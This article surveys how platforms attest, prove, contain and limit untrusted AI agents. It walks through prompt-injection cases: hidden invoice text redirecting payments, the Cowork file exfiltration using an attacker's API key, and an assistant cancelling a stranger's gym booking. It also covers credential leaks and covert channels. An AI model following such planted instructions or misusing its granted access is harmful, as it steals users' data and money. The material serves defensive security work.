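An attestation report can cover more than a build record does. Omega runs the language model on a graphics chip with its own attestation, so the final report covers the agent's code, the model, the policy, the user's input and the result. The invoice firm calls an outside company's model, which the report could include only if that company attested its machines too. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as a defense against models with backdoors. This catches a bad model that someone has swapped in, but if the model the firm chose already has a backdoor, the measurement will still match.

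### An agent that the platform cannot read

Attestation mainly protects operators and users from the platform. The platform usually learns little from an attestation report, because it loaded the software and could have computed the hash without the processor's help. Encryption that prevents the platform from reading customers' secrets also prevents it from inspecting a malicious agent.

Suppose the invoice firm has spent two years refining the rules its agent uses to spot duplicate invoices, and its cloud provider has just launched a competing bookkeeping product. The firm encrypts its image and releases the decryption key only to a confidential virtual machine with the right measurements. The provider then runs a program that it cannot read before or during execution. This is reasonable for the firm, but a thief could ask for the same arrangement. The platform's scanners could scan only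 an encrypted file, and if the agent attacked someone, investigators could not examine its memory.

The firm and the platform could agree on an outside reviewer, who reads the code in confidence and signs its hash. The platform would then need attestation to confirm that the secret program is the one the reviewer read. But the reviewer can't predict what code will do any better than other reviewers can, and has to repeat the review for every update.

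The platform and the operator could also put a supervisor inside the protected environment. If both can read the supervisor's code and the attestation report includes its measurement, the platform can confirm that the agent's requests pass through it while the agent's code stays secret. Omega has a supervisor like this, but it enforces policies that users and agent providers write, so a cloud company would have to add any rules of its own.

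Even if the firm agrees to neither, the platform keeps every control that works from outside the virtual machine. It can limit the machine's processor time, block network addresses and shut the machine down. Encryption prevents the host from inspecting the machine but gives the agent no new way to escape it. A platform that relies on inspection therefore loses most of its protection when it accepts a secret agent, while one that relies on containment loses much less.

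### What Omega costs

Bodea and colleagues built Omega because giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow and wasteful. Starting one took about 18 seconds, and AMD's processors support only about 500 per server. Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate them from the software that supervises them. A small monitor has the highest privilege and controls which memory all other software may use. Below it, the runtime starts the agents and checks their requests. The agents and the model server have the lowest privilege and no direct access to the network or disk, so they must request access through the runtime.

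Checking every component for every request would take too long, so Omega measures the unchanged parts once and reuses the results. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. After that, a new request adds about 0.2 seconds for its own input and output. The researchers compared Omega with three simpler arrangements:

| One of these per agent | Omega's start-up | Omega's time per turn | Omega's peak memory |
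|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 3.3 times slower | 36% longer | 1.54 GiB more in total |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 65 times faster | 7% longer | 18% as much |
| Confidential virtual machine | 181 times faster | 5% to 20% shorter | 9% as much |

A turn is one pass through the agent's loop. These times exclude measurement. The containers and ordinary virtual machines were faster partly because their graphics chip had its memory protection turned off. The added time seems acceptable for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply.

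However, the prototype did not yet use the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues timed a single switch between levels and estimated that the full design would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes. That is good evidence about speed, but nobody has tested whether an agent could break through the barrier between it and its supervisor.

The researchers did test the policies, using five kinds of attack. In one, injected instructions told the agent to add 1,000 to any transfer, and the user then asked it to send $125. Across the five, an agent without policies did what the attacker wanted at least 90% of the time, and an agent with policies never did. But they had written each policy with a particular attack in mind, and the transfer policy asks the user to approve each transfer, so it depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. The attacks also disrupted the agent's work, even with the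 policies on. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policies on.

### Attacks on the hardware

Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to check Omega's attestation protocol. It proved that when a user accepts the final report, a genuine copy of Omega computed the result from that user's request. The proof assumes that the processor's own reports are sound, and researchers have found ways to break that assumption.

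In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that records encrypted traffic using a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips. From that traffic, they recovered secret keys, including one used to sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report of what software is running. In StackWarp, which another group published in January 2026, hostile software on the host exploited a flaw in AMD processors to interfere with a confidential virtual machine while it ran, so the attack did not require physical access.

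Chipmakers can often patch flaws like StackWarp, and the invoice firm can then reject reports from unpatched machines. Physical attacks are harder to fix, and both Omega and Airlock exclude them. The company that owns a cloud server has the easiest physical access to it. So attestation protects the invoice firm fairly well from an intruder in the cloud company's systems or a curious administrator working remotely, but less well from the cloud company itself.

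### A program that carries its own proof

The computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s. The platform publishes a rule, the operator supplies a proof that the program obeys it, and the platform runs a small program that checks the proof. Suppose the rule is that the invoice agent may pay out at most $5,000 per session, and this part of its code makes the payments:

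```
total = 0
for each payment the model requests:
    if total + amount <= 5000:
        pay(supplier, amount)
        total = total + amount
```

The operator's proof claims that *total* is at most 5,000 at the start of every pass through the loop. From the code, the checker works out what has to be true for the claim to hold:

- At the start, *total* is 0, and 0 is at most 5,000.
- If the test succeeds, the new *total* is *total* + *amount*, which the test has just shown to be at most 5,000.
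- If the test fails, *total* stays the same.

All three are true, so the checker accepts the program without having to run the agent or predict what amounts the model will request. If a developer deleted the test, the operator would have to prove that *total* stays within 5,000 whatever amount the code adds. That is false when *total* is 3,600 and *amount* is 1,840, so no valid proof would exist and the checker would reject the upload.

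The operator can't attach a proof about some other program, because the checker works from the uploaded code. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The platform can refuse any upload without a valid proof, as the admission theorem allows.

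A checker could also help with the secret agent. The platform and the invoice firm could agree on a public checker and run it inside the protected environment. It would check the proof against the decrypted agent, report only the result to the platform, and start the agent if the proof was valid. Attestation would show the platform that the agreed checker had done this, while the firm's matching rules stayed secret.

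A proof holds only while the agent's code stays fixed, so each change needs a new proof, just as it would need a new review. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the methods that gain certainty by giving something up, such as a system's freedom to change itself.

### How far the cost has fallen

Until recently, few operators could have afforded to supply a proof for real software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

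The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. These tests cover only the inputs they try. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude then wrote the proofs, and the small core of the Rocq proof checker verified them.

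OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so some of the proofs cover repaired versions of the libraries. The fall in cost since seL4 is very large, although the comparison somewhat favors the new work, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new ones show only that a program does not crash.

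The proofs cover programs that run one thread at a time on a modeled processor that uses RISC-V, an open design. They do not cover faulty hardware or libraries that a program loads while it runs. They cover only the functions that the 239 tests call, so the tested libraries may have other bugs. The invoice agent is a Python program that loads many libraries and connects to several services, so proving the same thing about all of it would be much harder.

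It is also possible to prove some stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove that parts of another compression library, liblzma, use memory safely and produce the output that a mathematical model requires whenever the code finishes running. The agents needed 1,595 sessions for one decoding function, and people kept control of the model and the specifications. Memory safety, fixed limits and published file formats suit this kind of work because people can state them exactly.

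A proof about a program's source code may not cover the compiled program that runs. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in liblzma's release files, and a build script added it during compilation. A proof about the decoder's source code would not have covered it. Anthropic's proofs concern compiled code, so they would cover whatever a build script or a malicious compiler had added. But a proof that the program never crashes would not rule out a backdoor that causes no crashes.

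### Choosing what to prove

The proof about the payment cap has no errors, but the agent can still pay out more than $5,000. Suppose it has paid $3,600 and the model then requests a payment of −$3,600. The payment service rejects the request, but the code ignores the error and adds −$3,600 to *Total* anyway. *Total* is now 0, so the agent can pay another $5,000, for $8,600 in all. The platform wanted to limit the money that left the account, but the rule limited only the variable *Total*.

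Mistakes like this are common even among specialists. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for writing programs with proofs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems, all of which its creators had accepted. A specification can also be empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a condition that every number satisfies, so proving that a program meets it shows nothing about the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the hard part is choosing the specification and the assumptions, now that AI has made proofs easier to produce. Their company sells verification services, but the audit supports their conclusion.

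With proof-carrying code, the platform writes the rule, so an operator can't submit an empty one. A single rule can cover thousands of uploads, which justifies reviewing it carefully. But a rule that applies to every agent cannot cover specifics such as suppliers or invoices. It will mostly concern memory, network addresses and spending limits, and the platform can already enforce many such rules from outside the agent.

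The checker also has to be right, along with everything that connects the proof to the real machine. A review by the Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions behind one set of proofs about SP1, a virtual machine for RISC-V programs. The proofs are written in a proof language called Lean. They assume that Lean's core, the tool that extracted the design for the proofs, and the translation of the official RISC-V specification are correct. Lean also accepts axioms, which are statements that need no proof. A dishonest operator could add an axiom that the agent is safe and "prove" it in one line, so the platform has to decide which axioms to allow.

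For a platform, proofs may be most useful for its own software. Every agent depends on the same hypervisor, network filter and payment gateway, so a proof about one of these helps with every upload and requires no work from operators. Anthropic's project included a step in this direction, an interpreter for part of Python with a proof that it follows Python's rules. OpenNET reports that this interpreter matched the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases, but they show that a proof about a written description of Python may not hold for the Python people use.

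### The model's reply is an input

A proof about the invoice agent's code has to treat the model's reply as an unknown input, as the payment cap did with *amount*. What the operator can prove therefore has the form

$$\text{for every reply } r:\quad \text{what the code does with } r \text{ obeys the rule.}$$

A proof can show that the code enforces a payment cap, because the code can reject any reply that would exceed it. But no proof can show that the code always pays the supplier who sent the invoice, because the same code would pay a fraudster if the reply contained the fraudster's account number.

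The operator could assume that the model always returns the right account. This would make the proof easy, but it would leave everything the client was worried about unproven.

Proving something about the model itself would be much harder. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine its replies), so the invoice firm does not have them. Existing methods for proving properties of neural networks work best on far smaller networks and simpler questions, such as whether a slight change to a picture can change its label. The firm would also need a mathematical definition of "the right account" that worked for any page a client might upload, including one with hidden text.

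The operator can prove more about the agent's behavior if the model makes fewer decisions. For example, the model could return only the supplier's name, and the code could fetch the account number from the firm's database. If the agent cannot change the database, the operator could then prove that the agent pays only accounts on file, whatever the model replies. A new account number in white text would have no effect. The white text could still name another supplier listed in the database, and that payment would be consistent with the proof.

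## Containment: the boundary around the agent

Unlike a proof, which restricts an agent before it starts, containment restricts it while it runs. The platform puts the agent inside a boundary and controls what crosses it, whatever the code tries to do, so nobody has to understand the code first. Even if no reviewer could follow the invoice agent's Python code, the agent could not read another customer's files as long as the boundary held.

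### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem is half a century older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use somebody else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. In the invoice example, the customer is a client who uploads invoices, the program is the agent, and the owner is the invoice firm. Lampson pointed out that such a program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. The customer can see wrong results and complain about them, but will usually have no sign of a leak.

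A confined program cannot leak, even if its author wrote it to leak. Lampson accepted that confinement may break some programs that work when unconfined. He described confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. A platform can therefore confine an agent without first finding out what kind of agent it is.

The agent could get the data to its owner in many ways. It could remember the data until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also run up a bill whose amount encodes the data, since the owner receives the bill.

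The simplest rule that blocks all of these is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even asking the operating system to open a file is a call. A more useful rule is that any program a confined program calls must either also be confined or be trusted not to leak. The operating system cannot be confined, so it must be trusted, and the customer's protection depends on it.

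An agent platform has more to protect than Lampson's customer did, including its own machines and its other customers. But it usually doesn't try to hide a client's invoices from the invoice firm, which needs them to do its job.

### The reference monitor

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) described what the trusted part should be like. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to write and run programs on the same computer, and it had to assume that some of those people were hostile. Operating systems of the time contained 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code ran with full control of the machine. A mistake anywhere in it could let a hostile program take over, and Anderson saw no practical way to check it all.

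Anderson's solution was a reference monitor, a component that compares every access to data, programs or devices with a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. It has to meet three demands:

- Every access must go through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test, exhaustively if necessary.

Schneider's conditions for a monitor, set out nearly thirty years later, cover the first two demands. Size matters because people must be able to check the monitor to establish that it meets the other demands.

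Anderson also considered giving each user a virtual machine. This makes it hard for users to share data and programs, but Anderson thought it might suit systems whose users share only the hardware. Agent platforms are mostly like that; the invoice firm and its neighbors, for example, want to share only processors.

### Boundaries in use

A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call to the kernel. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a bug in how it handles one of these calls can let a hostile program take control too. The boundaries below differ mainly in what handles the agent's system calls.

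**Process restrictions.** Linux can restrict an ordinary program without putting it in a container. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines two Linux features, one that limits which files and network ports a program can use and one that blocks chosen system calls. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, and a small supervising program handles decisions that depend on details, such as the destination of a connection.

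Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the run time of a trivial command, while Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock in total. A database ran at full speed inside Sandlock. When the supervisor checked each network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for a model.

The agent still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so Sandlock depends on that kernel having no flaw the agent can exploit. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as whether Sandlock refused a forbidden file or connection. Sandlock passed all ten, but none of them attacked the kernel. Wang and Zheng write that a service running hostile programs for many customers should still use a microVM.

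**Containers.** A container also shares the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and found that the container-based one exposed the host's exact kernel version to programs inside it. Any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger is therefore present inside the container too.

The study also traced which system calls each product's isolation software made to the host during a light workload. The container software used 57 different calls, gVisor used 33, and Firecracker, a microVM program, used 13. An attacker who takes over the isolation software can try other calls, so it also matters whether the kernel blocks them. The kernel limited gVisor to 84 calls and Firecracker to 55, but it did not limit the container product or one of the microVM products. The study assumes a single firm running untrusted code on its own machines.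 It did not test whether one customer could attack another, which is what a platform most needs to know.

**gVisor** is a program from Google that acts as a kernel for a container. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes a limited set of calls to the host kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the part of the host kernel that gVisor can reach. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of healthcare agents, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20% to 40% on sequential file reads. Calls to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would not notice the overhead.

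**WebAssembly** is a compact format for programs. Software called a runtime executes each program, gives it its own block of memory, and lets it call only the functions that the host has chosen. The runtime has to be correct, because nothing else separates the program from the host's kernel. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) credits WebAssembly with near-native speed and a fast start. But getting an existing agent into the format is difficult. Someone would have to compile the invoice agent's Python interpreter and PDF library for WebAssembly, whereas a virtual machine can run them unchanged.

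**MicroVMs.** An agent in a microVM makes its system calls to its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, to reach the host. Amazon's engineers left most of the usual simulated devices out of Firecracker for this reason. The paper *Firecracker* reports that a microVM reaches the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, and that one server can create up to 150 microVMs a second.

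*Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, partly so that the host can choose exactly which communication channels the agent gets. The commercial sandbox services E2B and Vercel also use microVMs, according to Prasakis's *SideKernel* (2026). Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the code that simulates its devices.

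**Paired confidential virtual machines.** The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine, and the software that supervises it runs in another. Airlock, described below, works this way.

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What must work correctly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | Kernel | Host kernel, supervisor | About 5 ms at start-up |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | Host kernel, container software | About 300 ms to start |
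| gVisor | Part of the kernel | gVisor, the part of the host kernel it uses | About 200 ms to start; slower file reads |
| WebAssembly | Kernel, through the runtime | Runtime, host kernel | Fast start, near-native speed |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Processor, hypervisor | Processor, hypervisor, simulated devices | Under 125 ms to start; under 5 MB |
| Paired confidential machines (Airlock) | Processor, firmware | Processor, firmware, the supervisor's machine | Tasks take about 7% longer |

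The start-up times for Docker and gVisor are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures. Differences this small matter to a programmer whose coding assistant starts dozens of short commands a minute, but much less to the invoice firm, which needs one new environment per session. A platform that accepts uploads from strangers gains little by sharing its kernel with their code to save a tenth of a second.

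### A new environment for every session

Lampson required that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Platforms achieve something similar by destroying each session's environment. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes this as a way to stop data passing between sessions. If a caller reuses the identifier of a session that has ended, AWS creates a new environment.

This also limits how long a break-in lasts. Suppose one client uploads a PDF that exploits a bug in the invoice agent's PDF library and takes over the agent. The attacker can see whatever is in that session, but when the session ends, AWS destroys the microVM along with the attacker's program. The next client gets a clean copy of the agent. It still has the bug, so the attacker can break in again by uploading the PDF, but has to start over each time.

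Anything the agent has saved outside the microVM survives, such as a false bank account that the attacker wrote into the firm's supplier database.

Other services keep the environment for longer. In June, InfoQ (2026) described Lambda MicroVMs, an AWS service that suspends an idle microVM, saves its memory and disk, and later resumes it from that state. This lets a user return to a coding session after a break, but any program an intruder left running in the microVM resumes too.

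In August, InfoQ (2026) reported that AgentCore's *Instances* option allows sessions of up to fourteen days and lets several agents share one host. It is meant for long jobs, jobs that need GPUs or a lot of memory, and agents that work closely together. An attacker in such a session could have two weeks to work instead of eight hours. MicroVMs remain AWS's default for short tasks.

### How much of the agent goes inside

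Some developers put only the agent's commands in a sandbox. Willison (2026, *External sandboxes for coding agents*) released tools that let a coding assistant run as usual while every command it issues runs in a separate Linux sandbox, which can reach only chosen folders and network hosts. The three versions use WebAssembly, Apple's containers and a full virtual machine. Sandlock can also put a fresh sandbox around each command, or an agent can apply some of the restrictions to itself after it starts.

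This makes sense for developers who trust the assistant's program and worry about what the model will make it do. A platform has less reason to trust the program, because the operator wrote it. If the invoice firm were a front for thieves, its agent could steal from within its main loop without ever issuing a command. The platform must therefore put the whole agent, including its main loop, inside the boundary, as Anthropic's recommended configurations do.

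The operator can add smaller sandboxes inside the large one. The invoice agent could read each PDF in a sandbox with no network access and pass only the extracted text to the rest of the program. A PDF that took over the library then couldn't contact anyone. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to chain steps like this, each with its own restrictions, but they note that it doesn't control what one step passes to the next. The white text about a new bank account would still go through with the rest of the invoice's text.

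The inner sandboxes protect the firm and its clients from hostile documents. The platform cannot rely on them for its own protection, because a malicious operator would leave them out.

### Airlock

Researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft designed Airlock to contain an agent that has already taken over its own virtual machine, including the kernel, and may also have help from the host.

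The supervisor, the software that enforces the rules, usually runs on the host, where an agent that escapes to the host can disable it. If the supervisor shares a confidential virtual machine with the agent, the host can no longer interfere with it, but the agent might. Omega uses this arrangement and separates the two with privilege levels. Abdollahi and colleagues instead give the supervisor its own confidential virtual machine, isolated from both the agent's machine and the host.

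The agent's machine can reach the network and files only through two simulated devices, one for each, and the supervisor's machine operates both. Requests pass through memory that only these two machines can read. The processor's firmware sets up this memory, stops the agent's machine from sharing any other memory with the host, and blocks later changes to this setup. An attestation report also covers the setup, so an outside party can check it.

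If the invoice agent ran in Airlock, a connection to the payment service would go like this:

1. A small program next to the agent intercepts the request and passes it to the supervisor's machine.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of web request with the policy.
3. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor's machine writes a record of it to an outside ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and waits for a receipt.
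4. The supervisor's machine opens the connection itself and passes the data back and forth. It also adds the payment key, which the agent never has.

The agent could shut down or impersonate the intercepting program, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because the supervisor treats everything from the agent's machine as an untrusted request. The supervisor's machine also checks each file request against a list of paths before it reads or writes anything, and it doesn't follow links that lead outside the agent's folder.

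Abdollahi and colleagues claim four guarantees, all of which assume that the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's machine work correctly:

- The policy still applies to every file and network request after the agent has taken over its machine.
- The agent cannot directly read credentials kept in the supervisor's machine, which uses them only for approved requests.
- The host cannot read or change what passes between the two machines.
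- The agent cannot prevent or alter the log.

If an attacker took over the supervisor's machine, most of the log would survive because the ledger is stored elsewhere. The attacker could erase at most the last few seconds of records of file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests. Records of encrypted connections would already be safe, because those connections wait for their receipts. The log shows where the agent connected but not what it sent.

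Airlock does not protect against physical attacks, denial of service, wrong answers, or misuse of a service the agent is allowed to use. If the invoice agent paid a fraudster through the approved payment service, Airlock would allow the payment and record a connection to that service. Stored data needs separate protection, for example against someone who replaces the disk's contents with an older copy.

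In a test of how much Airlock slows an agent, the OpenClaw assistant ran twelve tasks, six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 seconds with it, an increase of 7%. Adding the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted connection had to wait about a quarter of a second. The increase is small because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, but the work done on the machine itself took 33% longer.

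Programs that move a lot of data would slow down more. Transfers between the two machines ran 51% to 70% slower than transfers within one machine. File access throughput fell by at most 14%, except when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, which cut throughput by 35%.

These measurements come from a cheap development board that imitates the necessary Arm security features in software, because no processor with those features was for sale. The researchers expect real hardware to be faster. They base their security claims on the design and do not report any attempts to break out of the prototype.

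Airlock does well on Anderson's first two demands, because every request has to go through the supervisor's machine and the agent can reach that machine only through the two devices. It does worse on size. The supervisor's machine contains a full Linux kernel as well as the supervisor, the policy software and the code for the devices, and all of it has to work correctly. That is far more than the 100,000 instructions that Anderson considered too many to check. The agent can directly reach only a small part of this code, which is an improvement, but a mistake in that part could still let the agent into the supervisor's machine.

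### The build needs a boundary too

A strong boundary around the running agent does not protect the platform if the operator can attack the platform during the build. GitGuardian's researchers attacked Smithery this way in 2025. Smithery ran its customers' tool servers on machines rented from the hosting company Fly.io, which separates programs with hardware virtualization, but the researchers did not have to break that separation.

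Smithery built each server from the customer's repository, using settings that the customer supplied. One setting named a folder, and Smithery failed to check that the folder was inside the repository. This flaw, called path traversal, allowed a customer's build to read the build machine's own files.

One of those files contained the credential, which belonged to Smithery's Fly.io account. The build machine used it to access Fly.io's container image registry, but the credential also gave control over the account's machines. The account held 3,243 applications, including part of Smithery's own infrastructure. Because the credential gave administrator access to the servers, isolating them from one another did not protect them.

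GitGuardian reported the problem on June 13, 2025. Smithery replaced the credential and deployed a partial fix the next day, and finished the repair on June 15.

Smithery could have prevented most of the damage either by checking the folder or by using a credential that gave access only to the image store. A platform should probably not rely on such checks alone, because a build runs the operator's instructions and there are many settings to get wrong. It can treat the build as a hostile agent, run it in a microVM that is destroyed afterwards, and keep all the platform's credentials outside. A separate program can then collect the finished image and store it. If someone later forgets to check a folder, the build can read only what is in a nearly empty microVM.

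### Covert channels

Lampson called a channel covert if it was not intended to carry information. His example was a program that varies its load on the computer, so that another program on the same machine can read the pattern of slowdowns as a message. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but with suitable coding it carries the message reliably as long as the first program has any effect on what the second observes.

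Suppose a malicious operator has two agents on the same server. One handles confidential files but has no network access, and the other has network access but no files. The first agent computes hard for a second to send a 1 and rests for a second to send a 0. The second agent times its own work, which slows when the first is busy, and records the result. The platform's network filter can't detect this transfer because the first agent sends no network traffic.

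Fixing bugs does not close a channel like this. As *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, covert channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Two programs that share a processor affect each other's speed, even if the hypervisor has no flaws.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer decide in advance what the channel would show. The system would then make the program match, for example by slowing it down or adding needless disk activity. A platform can also give a customer a whole server, so that no other customer's code is there to observe the channel. Both methods waste capacity that the platform could sell.

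Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How much this helps depends on the size of what the agent could steal. At one bit per second, an agent would need about 18 days to leak a 200 KB invoice, but AWS would end its session after eight hours. A 128-bit secret key would take just over two minutes. Slowing the channel therefore protects large collections of documents reasonably well but barely protects keys, which is a good reason to keep keys out of the agent's environment.

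Airlock also leaves some covert channels open. The agent's machine must still use a few simulated hardware settings that the host manages, and a host helping the agent could read a message in the values or the timing. Both machines also share a processor with the host.

The bill also remains a channel. Lampson classed it as legitimate because everyone knows it carries information to the program's owner. When the owner pays for computing time, the program can encode data in the amount of time it uses, and agent platforms normally charge the operator for that time. Lampson noted that this leak disappears if the customer pays for the computing instead. The invoice firm already sees its clients' invoices, so it would learn nothing new from its bill. The leak would matter more if an operator promised that it could never read the documents its agent processed.

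Covert channels are most useful to an agent that has no other way to send data out. The invoice agent has to contact a model provider and a payment service, and a thief who controlled it would probably try those connections first.

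## Granted authority: network, credentials and tools

Granted authority is the set of network destinations, credentials and tools that a contained agent may use. The invoice agent has a connection to the payment service, a key that the service accepts and a tool that submits payments. A thief who controls the agent can use these to steal money without breaking out of its microVM. The agent could not pay an invoice with no granted authority, so someone has to decide how much to grant, and the agent can do harm with whatever they grant.

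CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, describes a case in which no boundary failed. While booking a gym class for its user, a consumer assistant built on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation. The gym's booking system did not check who owned a reservation, and the assistant's access to it, though legitimate, did not limit whose reservations it could change.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

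The usual rule for granting access is the principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access unless a rule permits it, because a mistake in a list of permitted things usually blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

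Even a program with few privileges can misuse them on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own folder, where it kept statistics. The same folder contained the company's billing records. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

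Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers first added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and permit the holder to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have chosen the billing file without a capability for it.

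The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the right to spend a client's money, and the white text on the invoice gets it to use that right for a fraudster who has no such right. The problem is harder to fix in an agent because the model receives the firm's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text and may not distinguish between them.

Hardy's solution still works when applied outside the model. When a client uploads an invoice, the firm can give that session a token that works only for that client's account. Hidden text in the invoice might then misdirect that client's money, but not anyone else's. Microsoft follows a similar rule in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Before the model starts, the role of the person making the request determines which tools, memory and credentials are available, and the agent can never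 add to that person's authority.

### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access a folder the user chooses and contact only approved addresses. Anthropic's API, through which programs use its models, was an approved address because Cowork cannot work without it.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor described an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The user gave Cowork a document with hidden instructions, which included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload a file from the user's folder to the attacker's account, without needing the user's approval at any step. The file was a loan estimate that included partial social security numbers.

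The network filter allowed the transfer because the destination was on its list. As Anthropic puts it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now treats each entry as a grant of every function available at that address. The API returns answers to questions, but it also accepts file uploads to any customer's account.

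The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same way to get files out of Claude's chat product in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic first closed his report as a model safety issue, then accepted it as a security vulnerability. It was partly both. The model should not have followed the document's instructions, and nobody can yet guarantee that it won't, but Anthropic could fix the permission that let the files out.

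The fix is a proxy, a program that relays or blocks traffic. It passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

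A platform that runs strangers' agents should put this check outside the microVM, so that a hostile agent cannot tamper with it. If each proxy serves only one microVM, the platform can also tell where each request came from. Without such a check, the invoice agent could use a thief's key to send clients' invoices to its approved model provider, and the thief could then collect them from their own account there.

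### Identities with too much access

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported a different failure, in Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and deployed it normally. The platform gave the agent a default identity so it could use Google's services. One of the agent's tools requested the credentials for this identity from the machine it ran on and returned them to the researchers.

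With those credentials, the researchers could read everything in the customer's Google Cloud storage for that project, although the agent's job required none of it. They could also download container images from Google's restricted repositories and list other images they had not known about. In the Google-managed project that hosted the agent, they found files that named other internal storage areas. They tried to open one of those areas and could not.

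The credentials also carried broad scopes, which limit the Google services a credential can be used with. These scopes could have covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The agent would have needed a separate permission to open anyone's mail, and Google did not grant that by default. Google also told the researchers that the identity could not alter Google's production images, so an attacker could not have planted code in other customers' agents this way.

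Google changed its deployment process and revised its documentation to explain what the default identity can do. It recommends that customers replace the default with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. This works, but careless operators are the least likely to do it.

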